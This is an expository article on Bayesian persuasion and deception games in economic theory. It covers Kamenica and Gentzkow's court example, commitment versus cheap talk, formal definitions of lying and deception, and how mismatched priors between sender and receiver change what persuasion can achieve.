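# Mismatched priors and biased receivers in deception games: what a sender can gain

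## The sender, the receiver and the limits of deceiving a Bayesian

In game theory, a sender-receiver game models two players with unequal information. The sender knows, or can find out, something about the world that the receiver does not know. The receiver has to act, and both players care about the action. The sender controls what the receiver learns, and may well prefer an action that a fully informed receiver would not take. A deception game is a sender-receiver game in which the sender gains by leaving the receiver with worse beliefs. Economists use such models to study advertising, lobbying, financial disclosure and trials. Engineers use them for systems in which a sensor and the device that reads it serve different interests, and philosophers of biology use them for alarm calls and mimicry.

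How much the sender can gain depends on how the receiver turns messages into beliefs. The standard theory assumes an ideal receiver, who starts from correct probabilities and updates them on evidence using Bayes' rule. The sender's power over such a receiver is limited, and the limits can be calculated exactly. Many researchers have studied whether the shortcomings of real receivers help or hinder the sender, and they use the ideal receiver as the benchmark.

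### The game and the court example

The world is in one of several states, written ω. Each player has a prior, μ₀(ω), which is the probability that the player gives each state before any message. The sender picks a signalling scheme: a rule π(m | ω) that fixes how likely each message m is in each state. The receiver sees the message and works out a posterior, the revised probability of each state:

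μₘ(ω) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m | ω′) μ₀(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

The receiver then takes the action a that maximizes its expected payoff, where u(a, ω) is its payoff from a in state ω. The sender's payoff, v(a, ω), depends on the same action and state.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the version of the game that most later work starts from, and illustrated it with a trial. The prosecutor and the judge both know that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes a conviction, though slightly stronger evidence would make the judge strictly prefer to convict. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The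 prosecutor's scheme is an investigation, which consists of choices such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation uncovers the whole truth, the judge convicts in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that produces the message g ("guilty") for every guilty defendant and for each innocent one with probability 3/7, and otherwise produces the message i ("innocent").

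Of a hundred defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns the signal g for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. A judge who sees g therefore faces even odds, and so convicts all 60, even though everyone knows that only 30 are guilty and the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The prosecutor cannot get more convictions by changing this scheme. The judge acquits only when certain of innocence, because sending i for a guilty defendant would lose a conviction. On seeing g, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and convicts. If g were stronger evidence of guilt, the prosecutor could send it for more innocent defendants and still get convictions.

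### What Bayes' rule permits

Bayes' rule constrains the prosecutor in just one way. Write P(m) for the overall probability of message m. Multiplying out the formula for the posterior gives P(m) μₘ(ω) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω). Now add up over all messages. In each state the probabilities of the messages sum to one, so

Σ P(m) μₘ(ω) = μ₀(ω), summing over messages m.

The posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes-plausible. In the court example, the judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior.

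They also proved the converse, which is more useful. Any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors comes from some scheme, which can be found by rearranging the formula: π(m | ω) = μₘ(ω) P(m) / μ₀(ω). For an innocent defendant and the message g, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7. The sender can therefore choose a spread of beliefs with the right average, without considering particular tests or witnesses. The probability of conviction cannot exceed 0.6, because each conviction needs a posterior of guilt of at least 0.5 and the posteriors must average 0.3.

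A graphical method called concavification handles less tidy games. It starts with a plot of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the plot is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. The next step is to draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the best expected payoff that any scheme can achieve, because each point on a straight stretch is a weighted average of the two ends, and the beliefs at those ends are the posteriors to aim for. At a prior of 0.3 the height is 0.6. The value of persuasion is the gain over saying nothing, which is also 0.6 because silence would earn 0. At a prior of 0.1 the value would be 0.2, and from 0.5 upwards it is zero, since the judge convicts anyway.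 Kamenica and Gentzkow credit the construction to earlier work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on repeated games.

The best kind of scheme depends on the shape of the plot. The sender should reveal nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and everything if the payoff is convex. The prosecutor's payoff is neither, and the prosecutor gains from a partly random scheme because the payoff jumps at 0.5. In *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) proved that if the receiver is trying to identify the state and the sender's payoff has no jumps, the best scheme reveals either everything or nothing.

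### Commitment and cheap talk

All this assumes that the prosecutor is committed to the investigation once it has begun. Suppose instead that the prosecutor privately learns the truth and can then say anything without penalty. A prosecutor who wants a conviction will say g whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the judge learns nothing from the message, still believes the probability of guilt is 0.3, and acquits. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, note that acquitting every defendant is the only possible outcome. The prosecutor therefore wins no cases without commitment, compared with 60 percent with it.

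Costless messages from an uncommitted sender are cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel first analysed in 1982. Cheap talk calls for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Under commitment, the sender publicly chooses a strategy first, and only the receiver has to best-respond. Engineers call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. Because the sender's strategy no longer has to be a best response, commitment can never lower the sender's best payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed that the best payoff under commitment is an upper bound on what the sender can gain in any communication game with the same preferences and prior, whether messages are costly, verifiable or free.

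Commitment changes the form of the messages as well as the payoff. *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2015) compares the equilibria with and without commitment for a state that can take any value on a line. In the Crawford–Sobel game, which has no commitment, the sender's bias forces coarse messages, each covering a range of states. When the sender can commit, the variables are normally distributed and losses are quadratic, the best scheme is a linear function of what the sender knows.

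Kamenica and Lin proved that, for almost all preferences over finitely many states and actions, commitment helps the sender exactly when the best committed scheme involves randomising. The court example shows why a randomised scheme needs commitment. On learning that a defendant is innocent, the prosecutor is supposed to send g only three times in seven but would like to send it every time, so the restraint is believable only if the prosecutor has committed to it beforehand. With two available actions and a great many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences.

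In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) found a graphical answer for cheap talk too, for senders who want the same action in every state. They replace the lowest concave curve above the payoff plot with the lowest quasiconcave one, meaning a curve that never rises again after falling. The prosecutor's payoff is a step that never falls, so it is already quasiconcave, and its height at 0.3 is zero.

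Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that full commitment is more realistic than it looks. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the unfavourable evidence. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, and schools publish grading policies. The result also holds if the sender can withhold findings, provided that whatever the sender reports is verifiable.

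Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, studied the intermediate case, in which a sender commissions a report and has some chance of influencing it. In the court example, suppose that with probability q the prosecutor can overwrite the report, and the judge cannot tell. An overwritten report always reads g. As long as q is at most 3/7, the prosecutor can compensate by making the honest investigation stricter, so that innocent defendants still get g three times in seven overall and convictions stay at 60 percent. Once q passes 3/7, too many innocent defendants get g however strict the honest investigation is, so the judge stops convicting and the prosecutor's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0. Lipnowski and colleagues found that such sudden drops can occur more generally.

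### Lying, persuading and deceiving

Did the prosecutor deceive the judge? Everyday language runs together several things that the theory has to keep apart.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie solely by the accepted meaning of words. A message that means "the state is one of these" is a lie if the true state is not among them. If g means "this defendant is guilty", it is a lie whenever the defendant is innocent, but if it means only "the test came back positive", it is true. Kazıklı and colleagues instead classify the sender's scheme. They call it truthful hiding of information if it groups states together without randomising. They call it misinformation, and suggest that one may see it as lying, if it uses several messages for one state and also uses one of those messages for another state. The prosecutor's scheme is misinformation by this standard.

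Sobel suggests calling a message persuasive if it leads the receiver to take a different action from the one they would have taken based on the prior alone, as g does.

Deception, in Sobel's account, is about beliefs. A message is deceptive if, by the sender's own model of how the receiver interprets messages, it leaves the receiver with worse beliefs than some other message would have. Formally, m is deceptive in state θ if there is an available message n, after which the receiver gives θ some positive probability, such that

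μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ, with p < 1 and ρ(θ) = 0.

The receiver's beliefs after m are a mixture of the beliefs after n and beliefs that rule out the truth. With two states, this means the receiver assigns the truth a lower probability after m than after n. Suppose a prosecutor sees the truth and then follows the announced scheme. When the defendant is innocent, the judge assigns innocence a probability of 0.5 after g, but would have assigned it 1 after i. So g is deceptive, even though the judge has made no mistake. Sobel reaches the same conclusion for cheap-talk equilibria with the same structure.

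Lying is different from deceiving. Sellers overpraise their goods and referees overpraise their students, but these lies deceive no one if everyone expects the exaggeration and discounts it exactly. A seller who truthfully discloses only half of what would matter, when full disclosure was possible, deceives without lying. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender, such as a manager reporting to investors, who faces a separate penalty for each. The penalty for lying grows with the distance between the report and what the reporting language prescribes, and the penalty for deception grows with the distance between what investors come to believe and what the manager believes. Stiffer penalties for lying reduce exaggeration but make reports less informative, because managers then pass on the flaws of the language along with the facts. Stiffer penalties for deception make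 reports more informative but also more exaggerated, and investors see through the exaggeration.

Sobel's definition of deception does not refer to anyone's payoff. He uses a separate word, damage, for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision than another message would have. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines combine the two, treating a practice as deceptive only if it also has a material effect on the consumer.

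Philosophers also disagree about what counts as deception. The traditional analysis defines it as intentionally causing a false belief, which leaves out animals that form no intentions and poker bluffs that merely raise a doubt. Many students of animal signalling therefore require only that the signal be misleading and that its sender benefit from sending it, the second condition being there to exclude accidents. Brian Skyrms gave this view its best-known formal version in 2010, adding that the receiver must lose. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but reject nearly all of his details.

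Fallis and Lewis first object to Skyrms's definition of "misleading", which covers any signal that raises the probability of a false state. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and you turn over the third, which is empty. The probabilities go from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, yet nobody would say you had been misled. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. This has an awkward consequence for the firefly *Photuris*, whose females imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the risk, the flash raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion and rules out only the possibility that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis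 conclude that the flash is sneaky but no longer deceptive.

Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's test for "benefit", which compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would have received if the receiver had been fully informed. In a game they construct, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. The sender would have earned 0 from a fully informed receiver, but 12 by sending an uninformative signal, so a sender who misleads in that game may be making a mistake. Fallis and Lewis also see no reason why the receiver must lose, since people tell white lies for the hearer's sake.

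Others have abandoned the benefit-based view. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a use of a signal deceptive when it would undermine the receiver's response if it became more common. Gregory McWhirter looks for individuals who use a signal differently from the rest of their population. *Deception as Mimicry* argues that the game-theoretic approaches have not produced any adequate definition.

The prosecutor's message g for an innocent defendant is deceptive under both Sobel's definition and Fallis and Lewis's, since it lowers the probability of the truth from 0.7 to 0.5, benefits the prosecutor and is no accident. The definitions differ on messages that make the receiver's beliefs more accurate than the prior, but less accurate than the sender could have made them. Sobel counts these as deceptive, while Fallis and Lewis say they only keep someone in the dark. Sobel doesn't use the prior as the baseline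 because, with that baseline, a sender could count as deceptive whatever the message if the receiver's beliefs were poor and no message would shift them. He instead compares messages the sender could have chosen, so his definition is better suited to asking what a sender gains by choosing one over another.

### Why a correct Bayesian does not lose on average

A receiver can always ignore the message, so no scheme can leave a correct Bayesian worse off on average than silence would.

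Let a₀ be the action that the receiver would take on the prior alone. After any message m, the receiver either keeps a₀ or switches to an action with a higher expected payoff under the new beliefs, so the chosen action's expected payoff is at least that of a₀. Averaged over messages with weights P(m), the receiver's payoff with the scheme is therefore at least the payoff of always taking a₀, which equals the payoff with no message because the posteriors average out to the prior. This result holds whatever the sender's motives.

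Decision theorists know this result from a setting without a sender. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The result does not always carry over to games, because a player who is known to be better informed can end up worse off when others adjust their behaviour. Here the receiver acts last and alone, so no other player is left to adjust.

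In the court example, the guarantee holds, but the judge gains nothing. A judge with no information acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. Under the prosecutor's scheme, the judge is right about all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, which again makes 70. The 30 errors are now innocent people convicted instead of guilty people acquitted, but this judge minds both equally, so the prosecutor gets the entire benefit of the investigation. Some receivers do better, and Lipnowski and colleagues show that a receiver can even gain when the sender's commitment weakens.

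The guarantee is only that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", in Sobel's phrase. In some states, a message will still lead to a worse decision than another message would have. The receiver knows this in advance, but the only defence is to stop listening, which by the argument above is never an improvement.

The proof makes four assumptions about the receiver, each of which can fail. First, the receiver's prior is correct, since it supplies the weights in the average. A judge whose prior of 0.3 is incorrect will still expect not to lose, but may be wrong. Second, the receiver updates correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that, among rules that systematically distort beliefs, only Bayes' rule ensures both that better information never hurts, whatever the decision, and that it sometimes strictly helps. Third, the receiver chooses by expected payoff, without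 overweighting or underweighting any probabilities. Fourth, the receiver interprets the message according to the scheme the sender is actually using.

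## When sender and receiver start from different priors

A receiver who starts from the wrong prior can still apply Bayes' rule correctly, so prior mismatch is a mild departure from the ideal, but it is enough to change what a sender can gain.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, kept Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, including the sender's commitment, but let the two players' priors differ. Each player knows the other's prior, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Both give every state a positive probability, so evidence could in principle convince either of them of anything. They agree on the likelihoods, the probability of each message in each state. For example, a prosecutor and a judge may disagree about how many defendants are guilty, but not about how often a forensic test wrongly points to an innocent person. The sender has no private information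 when choosing the scheme, so the choice reveals nothing about the state.

### From one player's posterior to the other's

Write s₀(ω) and r₀(ω) for the priors of the sender and the receiver, and sₘ(ω) and rₘ(ω) for their posteriors after message m. Let k(ω) = r₀(ω) / s₀(ω) be the ratio of the priors in state ω. Then

rₘ(ω) = k(ω) sₘ(ω) / Σ k(ω′) sₘ(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

Multiplying each state's probability in the sender's posterior by the ratio of priors, k(ω) = r₀(ω)/s₀(ω), and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the receiver's posterior. By Bayes' rule, rₘ(ω) is proportional to π(m | ω) r₀(ω), which equals π(m | ω) s₀(ω) k(ω). The product of the first two factors is proportional to sₘ(ω), so rₘ(ω) is proportional to sₘ(ω) k(ω).

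Suppose the prosecutor's prior of guilt is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.4. The ratio of the judge's prior to the prosecutor's is then 4/3 for guilt and 6/7 for innocence. Evidence that brings the prosecutor to 0.5 brings the judge to about 0.61, whatever investigation produced it, because the formula that converts the prosecutor's posterior into the judge's does not contain the scheme π.

For this reason Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement gives the sender no new ways to move beliefs. The sender's own posteriors must still average to the sender's prior, and each of them fixes the receiver's posterior. The sender therefore has the same range of schemes as before, each leading to one determinate pair of beliefs. (Noise in the channel would narrow that range, but if both players understood the noise, the formula would still hold for whatever message arrived.)

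Different priors change how often the sender expects each belief to come about, because players who disagree about the probabilities of the states also disagree about the probabilities of the messages. The sum in the formula's denominator is the probability that the receiver gave to message m, divided by the probability that the sender gave to it. The receiver's posteriors average to the receiver's prior when weighted by the receiver's message probabilities, but generally not when weighted by the sender's. A sender can therefore expect to shift the receiver's beliefs in a particular direction, which is impossible when both share a prior.

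Concavification still finds the best scheme. The only change is that the plot runs over the sender's posterior, and the formula gives what the receiver will believe and do at each point. Alonso and Câmara also give an equivalent version with a single prior, in which the sender adopts the receiver's prior and the sender's payoff in each state is multiplied by s₀(ω) / r₀(ω). A sender who thinks a state twice as likely as the receiver does will choose the same scheme as one who shares the receiver's prior but gives that state's payoffs twice the weight. Alonso and Câmara prefer the version with two priors because the reweighted payoffs are often hard to interpret economically.

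The formula also makes the receiver's posterior a fixed function of the sender's, so anyone who trusts the sender's prior could describe a mismatched prior as a kind of updating error.

### A judge who is too lenient or too severe

In the court example, keep the prosecutor's prior at 0.3 and let the judge's prior of guilt be r, somewhere below 0.5. The prosecutor again sends g for every guilty defendant and for a fraction x of the innocent ones. On seeing g, the judge's probability of guilt is r / (r + (1 − r)x). It stays at 0.5 or above as long as x is at most r / (1 − r), so the prosecutor picks exactly that fraction and expects a conviction rate of

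0.3 + 0.7 × r / (1 − r).

| Judge's prior of guilt | Innocent defendants who get g | Conviction rate the prosecutor expects | Conviction rate the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.378 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.475 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.767 | 0.8 |
| 0.49 | 96% | 0.973 | 0.98 |

A judge who suspects defendants more than the prosecutor does needs less convincing, so the prosecutor can use a looser investigation. If the judge's prior probability of guilt, r, is 0.2, the investigation has to be stricter, and the expected conviction rate falls by 12.5 percentage points from the common-prior benchmark of 0.6. If r is 0.4, the rate rises by 16.7 points. The rise is larger than the fall because r / (1 − r) increases faster as r approaches 0.5. If the prosecutor is equally likely to face either judge and learns which one before designing the investigation,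 the expected conviction rate averages 0.621, so in this example errors that cancel out across judges still favour the sender slightly.

However sceptical the judge is, the prosecutor can secure a conviction with probability at least 0.3, because revealing the whole truth still convicts all the guilty. The best judge for the prosecutor is one whose prior probability of guilt is 0.5 or higher, since that judge would convict without any persuasion.

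In the graphical method, the disagreement only moves the step in the prosecutor's payoff. When the payoff is plotted against the prosecutor's own posterior, the step is at 0.5 when the priors agree, 0.39 with the more suspicious judge and 0.63 with the more sceptical one. Dividing 0.3 by each of these values gives the conviction rates in the table.

### The politician and the bureaucrat

The prosecutor can gain even under a common prior. In Alonso and Câmara's main example, the sender gains only because the sender's and receiver's priors differ.

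A politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard at implementing a new policy. The policy's benefit to the agency is θ, and the bureaucrat gets a payoff of θa − a²/2 from effort a. The best effort is therefore the bureaucrat's expected value of θ. The politician's payoff is a. Before launching the policy, the politician can design a pilot study, and both will see the result.

If the sender and the bureaucrat share a prior, no pilot can raise average effort. Effort equals the bureaucrat's expectation of θ, and the average of that expectation over the pilot's possible results equals its value before the pilot.

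Now suppose θ can be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and so expects θ to be 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, and so expects 1.7. Without a pilot, effort is 1.7. The politician privately thinks the bureaucrat is too optimistic but welcomes the extra effort. A pilot that revealed θ exactly would seem like a mistake to the politician, who would expect it to lower average effort to 1.1.

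The best pilot reveals only whether θ is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, the bureaucrat is left with the values 1 and 2, at odds of 0.10 to 0.50, and expects

(0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 2) / 0.60 = 1.83.

The politician gives the second result a probability of 0.90 and so expects average effort of 0.90 × 1.83 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it a probability of 0.60 and expects 0.60 × 1.83 + 0.40 × 1.5 = 1.7, which is the same as the effort without a pilot.

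Both results of the pilot are true, and the bureaucrat interprets each correctly given their own prior. The gain arises because the politician is almost certain that θ is 1. After a pilot that only rules out 1.5, the bureaucrat thinks θ is probably 2, while the politician expects it to be about 1.06.

Alonso and Câmara's *Online Appendix* gives a rule for deciding which states to pool. For any two states, multiply the difference between their values of θ by the fall in s₀/r₀ from the lower state to the higher one. The product is the value to the sender of pooling them. It is positive only if the receiver, considering just those two states, gives the higher one a greater relative probability than the sender does. Roughly, the sender pools states when the receiver is too optimistic about the higher one and separates them when the receiver is too pessimistic. In the example, s₀/r₀ is 8.5, 0.25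 and 0.1 at θ = 1, 1.5 and 2, so pooling 1 with 2 is worth 8.4, pooling 1 with 1.5 is worth 4.125, and pooling 1.5 with 2 is worth 0.075. The politician pools 1 with 2 and keeps 1.5 separate.

### Why the number of states matters

The example has three states because the politician could not have gained with only two. Suppose θ could only be 1 or 2, and the bureaucrat was again more optimistic than the politician. Any pilot result that raised the bureaucrat's effort would be evidence that θ = 2. The politician considers that state less likely than the bureaucrat does, so the politician would expect such results less often and would do best to run no pilot.

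Alonso and Câmara proved that this obstacle almost disappears once there are three or more states. Their theorem covers receivers whose action depends only on the expected value of some quantity, and senders whose payoff changes smoothly with the action and is not flat. Such a sender gains from some scheme for almost every pair of priors, whether the receiver is a sceptic, whom the sender would like to move towards its own view, or a believer, whose prior already suits the sender better than agreement would.

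A graph of the ratio s₀/r₀ against θ, with one point for each state, explains the difference between two states and three. A sender who always wants a higher action gains unless all the points lie on one straight line that is flat or slopes downwards. The line is flat when the priors are identical. Two points always lie on a line, and it slopes downwards whenever the receiver is more optimistic than the sender. Three points lie on a line only by coincidence, and a small change to either prior would move them off it. The theorem guarantees this sender some gain but sets no lower limit on its size, so in many cases the gain may be too small to justify the cost of a study.

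The theorem holds even when the two players' interests are directly opposed. In one of Alonso and Câmara's applications, a challenger wants to choose a campaign platform that matches an unknown state, and the incumbent wants the challenger to miss. Under the incumbent's prior, the challenger's expected squared error is the squared gap between their expectations plus the variance of the state. Any information reduces the variance, which hurts the incumbent. With three or more states, the incumbent can nearly always find a scheme that widens the gap enough to outweigh this loss.

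Some senders cannot gain from persuasion under any priors. If the sender and receiver share a prior, persuasion is worthless for every such prior exactly when the sender's expected payoff is concave in the receiver's belief. This payoff is a sum of terms, one for each state, and each term is the receiver's probability of that state times the sender's payoff there from the action the receiver's belief leads to. If their priors can differ, persuasion is worthless for every pair of priors exactly when each term is concave by itself. The condition is stricter because some pairs of priors put almost all the weight on one state, so the other terms are too small to offset a lack of concavity in that state's term.

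The condition holds in a case with two states, low and high, where the receiver wants the action to match the state. The sender wants an action no higher than the low state when the state is high, and no lower than the high state when the state is low. Evidence that leads the receiver to raise the action therefore also persuades the sender that it should be lower. With a third state, the sender gains for almost every pair of priors, even when preferences are this opposed.

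Alonso and Câmara use the theorem to address a puzzle about lobbying. Kamenica and Gentzkow had considered a lobby that commissions research to influence a rational politician, and found that under a common prior it should commission either a fully revealing study or none. Yet studies that an industry pays for often seem to favour the industry. If the lobby and the politician have different priors, a partly revealing study is often the best choice, and the lobby will be more optimistic than the politician about the result. Alonso and Câmara suspect something similar in trials of police body cameras in the United States, where every officer was free to watch the recording before writing a report. The designers could have made some officers write first, at no extra cost, to measure how much viewing the recording changed the reports. This explanation of the design is plausible, but different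 priors are not the only possible reason for it.

### Each side expects the evidence to prove it right

The politician's pilot is odd because it separates out the middle cases but leaves the best and worst together. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a result that explains why the sender needs such an odd design.

Anne and Bob have different priors about a question with two possible answers, but they agree on the likelihoods. Anne expects information to bring Bob's posterior, on average, closer to her prior, and she expects a more informative experiment to bring it closer still. Bob likewise expects information to bring Anne's posterior closer to his prior. Kartik and colleagues call this "information validates the prior". If an experiment fully reveals the truth, Bob's posterior on an answer will be 1 if that answer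 is true and 0 if it is false, so Anne's expectation of his posterior equals her prior.

The proof uses the prior-ratio formula to plot Bob's posterior against Anne's. Both are 0 when the evidence is conclusive one way and 1 when it is conclusive the other way. In between, the curve bows upwards if Bob started with the higher prior. A more informative experiment spreads Anne's posteriors further apart without changing their average, and because the curve bows upwards, this lowers the average of Bob's posteriors. Anne therefore expects the experiment to bring Bob's posterior down towards hers. If Bob started with the lower prior, the curve bows downwards and she expects the experiment to bring his posterior up.

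In the court example, too, the prosecutor expects the judge's belief to move, on average, toward the prosecutor's own prior of 0.3. If the judge's prior is 0.4, the prosecutor's best scheme will, by the prosecutor's estimate, raise the judge's belief to 0.5 with probability 0.767 and otherwise lower it to 0, for an average of 0.383. If the judge's prior is 0.2, the average will be 0.2375. The prosecutor gains from facing the judge at 0.4 despite expecting that judge to become less suspicious on average, because convictions depend on how often the judge's belief reaches 0.5, not on its average.

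Both players expect evidence to shrink their disagreement, though a particular result may widen it. Suppose that Anne's prior is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.1, and that a test is right 80 percent of the time in either state. A positive result raises Anne's belief to 0.8 and Bob's to 0.31, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.49. A negative result lowers their beliefs to 0.2 and 0.03, so the gap shrinks to 0.17. Anne thinks the two results are equally likely and expects a gap of 0.33, while Bob thinks a negative result is more likely and expects a gap of 0.26.

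With more than two states, the theorem needs two further conditions. The priors must be ordered, so that the ratio of one to the other rises steadily from the lowest state to the highest. The experiment must also be ordered, so that its results can be ranked from bad news to good. The politician's and bureaucrat's priors meet the first condition, but the pilot breaks the second because "not 1.5" is both the best news and the worst. The politician can therefore expect the bureaucrat's average estimate to rise to 1.8, further from the politician's own 1.1 than before. Kartik and colleagues point out that a sender whose payoff is concave in the receiver's expectation gains nothing from persuasion if the priors are ordered, the receiver's prior already favours the sender and only ordered experiments are available. The politician's advantage therefore depends on being free to design an unordered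 pilot. A politician limited to ordinary pilots, which give more or less precise readings of θ, would do better to run none.

The theorem gives a sender facing a sceptic a reason to look for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives* (2007), Che and Kartik study an adviser who wants the same decision as the decision maker in every state but has a different prior. The adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Advisers who disagree with the decision maker work harder to find evidence, both because they expect it to bring the decision maker round and because they know silence will be treated as a sign that they are hiding something. But they also hide evidence that goes against their opinion. Che and Kartik find that the decision maker should still choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least slightly, since a small difference gives the adviser noticeably more reason to work, while the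 loss from hidden evidence is almost zero.

Kartik and colleagues also apply the theorem to falsification. In their model, the sender shares the receiver's prior but has since learned something privately, and can exaggerate it at a cost. A sender who has inflated the receiver's belief now disagrees with the receiver, and so expects any outside information to pull that belief back down. Better outside information therefore makes exaggeration less profitable, so the sender exaggerates less and the receiver learns more. This result depends on the sender's payoff being linear in the receiver's belief. Without that assumption, the effect reverses in some of their examples.

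*Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models a sender who dislikes being seen to disagree with the receiver but is indifferent to what the receiver does. The sender reveals only evidence that both would interpret in much the same way, which tends to be evidence that fits the more confident player's prior. The receiver learns more when the sender's prior mean is further from the receiver's own, but the sender prefers to talk to people who already think as the sender does.

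### Is the gain real?

The politician's gain of 0.1 is an expected gain under the politician's own prior. Alonso and Câmara say they are "agnostic as to the true distribution" of the states because they aim to explain which scheme a sender will choose, not whether that scheme actually benefits the sender.

If P is the true probability that θ is 1.5, average effort under the pilot is 1.83 − P/3. This is 1.8 if the politician's figure of 0.10 is right, and 1.7 if the bureaucrat's figure of 0.40 is right, in which case the pilot achieves nothing. The full gain is therefore real only if the politician is right about this middle state, but there is some gain as long as the bureaucrat overestimates its probability. A sender who is wrong about which way the receiver errs will lose by persuading. At a true probability of 0.7, for example, effort would fall to 1.6, and the politician would have done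 better without a pilot.

The prosecutor runs less risk because the best investigation depends only on the judge's prior. A prosecutor who is wrong about the number of guilty defendants still chooses the best investigation and only mispredicts the number of convictions. If the judge's prior is 0.4, the prosecutor predicts 76.7 convictions per hundred defendants, but there will be 80 if the judge's prior is correct. Without an investigation, the judge would convict no one.

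The pilot is much like a bet that both sides expect to win. The politician expects it to increase effort, while the bureaucrat expects average effort to stay the same but be better matched to the facts, raising the bureaucrat's expected payoff from 1.445 to 1.458. Under the politician's prior, the pilot leaves the bureaucrat worse off. They cannot both be right, and each knows what the other thinks, which raises the question of why neither reconsiders.

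### Should a rational receiver learn from the disagreement?

Most economic theory assumes a common prior, meaning that people's beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. Disagreement is then evidence. A judge at 0.2 who hears that the prosecutor is at 0.3 should infer that the prosecutor knows something and raise the estimate. The prosecutor should take the judge's doubts just as seriously. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge, even if their information differs. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that such people will reach agreement by announcing their beliefs in turn. Under this assumption, the open disagreement in Alonso and Câmara's model could not last long enough for a sender to use it.

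In practice, open disagreement does last. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, cite a survey that followed opinion through the murder trial of O. J. Simpson. During jury selection, 54 percent of white respondents and 10 percent of black respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty. By the end of closing arguments, the figures were 70 and 12 percent. After the verdict, when the whole country knew how sharply opinion had split, they were still 63 and 15 percent. This shows that people do not behave as Aumann's theorem predicts. The disagreement could come from different priors or from poor updating, and Sethi and Yildiz note that Aumann himself allowed for both explanations.

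Different priors can also be defended on principle. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Alonso and Câmara add that Bayes' rule gives people a way to process new information but very little guidance on which prior to start from. Without experiments or records to bring their beliefs together, people can follow the rule and still start from different priors. A judge who believes that the prosecutor's prior of 0.3 reflects no hidden evidence has nothing to learn from it.

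This reply treats a prior as something like a taste. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that a prior is more like an instrument reading, whose reliability its owner should question. He imagines each person at an earlier stage, before they know which prior they will have. Their actual prior must match what this earlier self would believe on learning who had received which prior, a condition he calls pre-rationality. A person who meets this condition must believe that their own prior would have been different only in circumstances where the facts were likely to be different. They must also believe that other people's priors track the facts only to the extent that those priors track their own.

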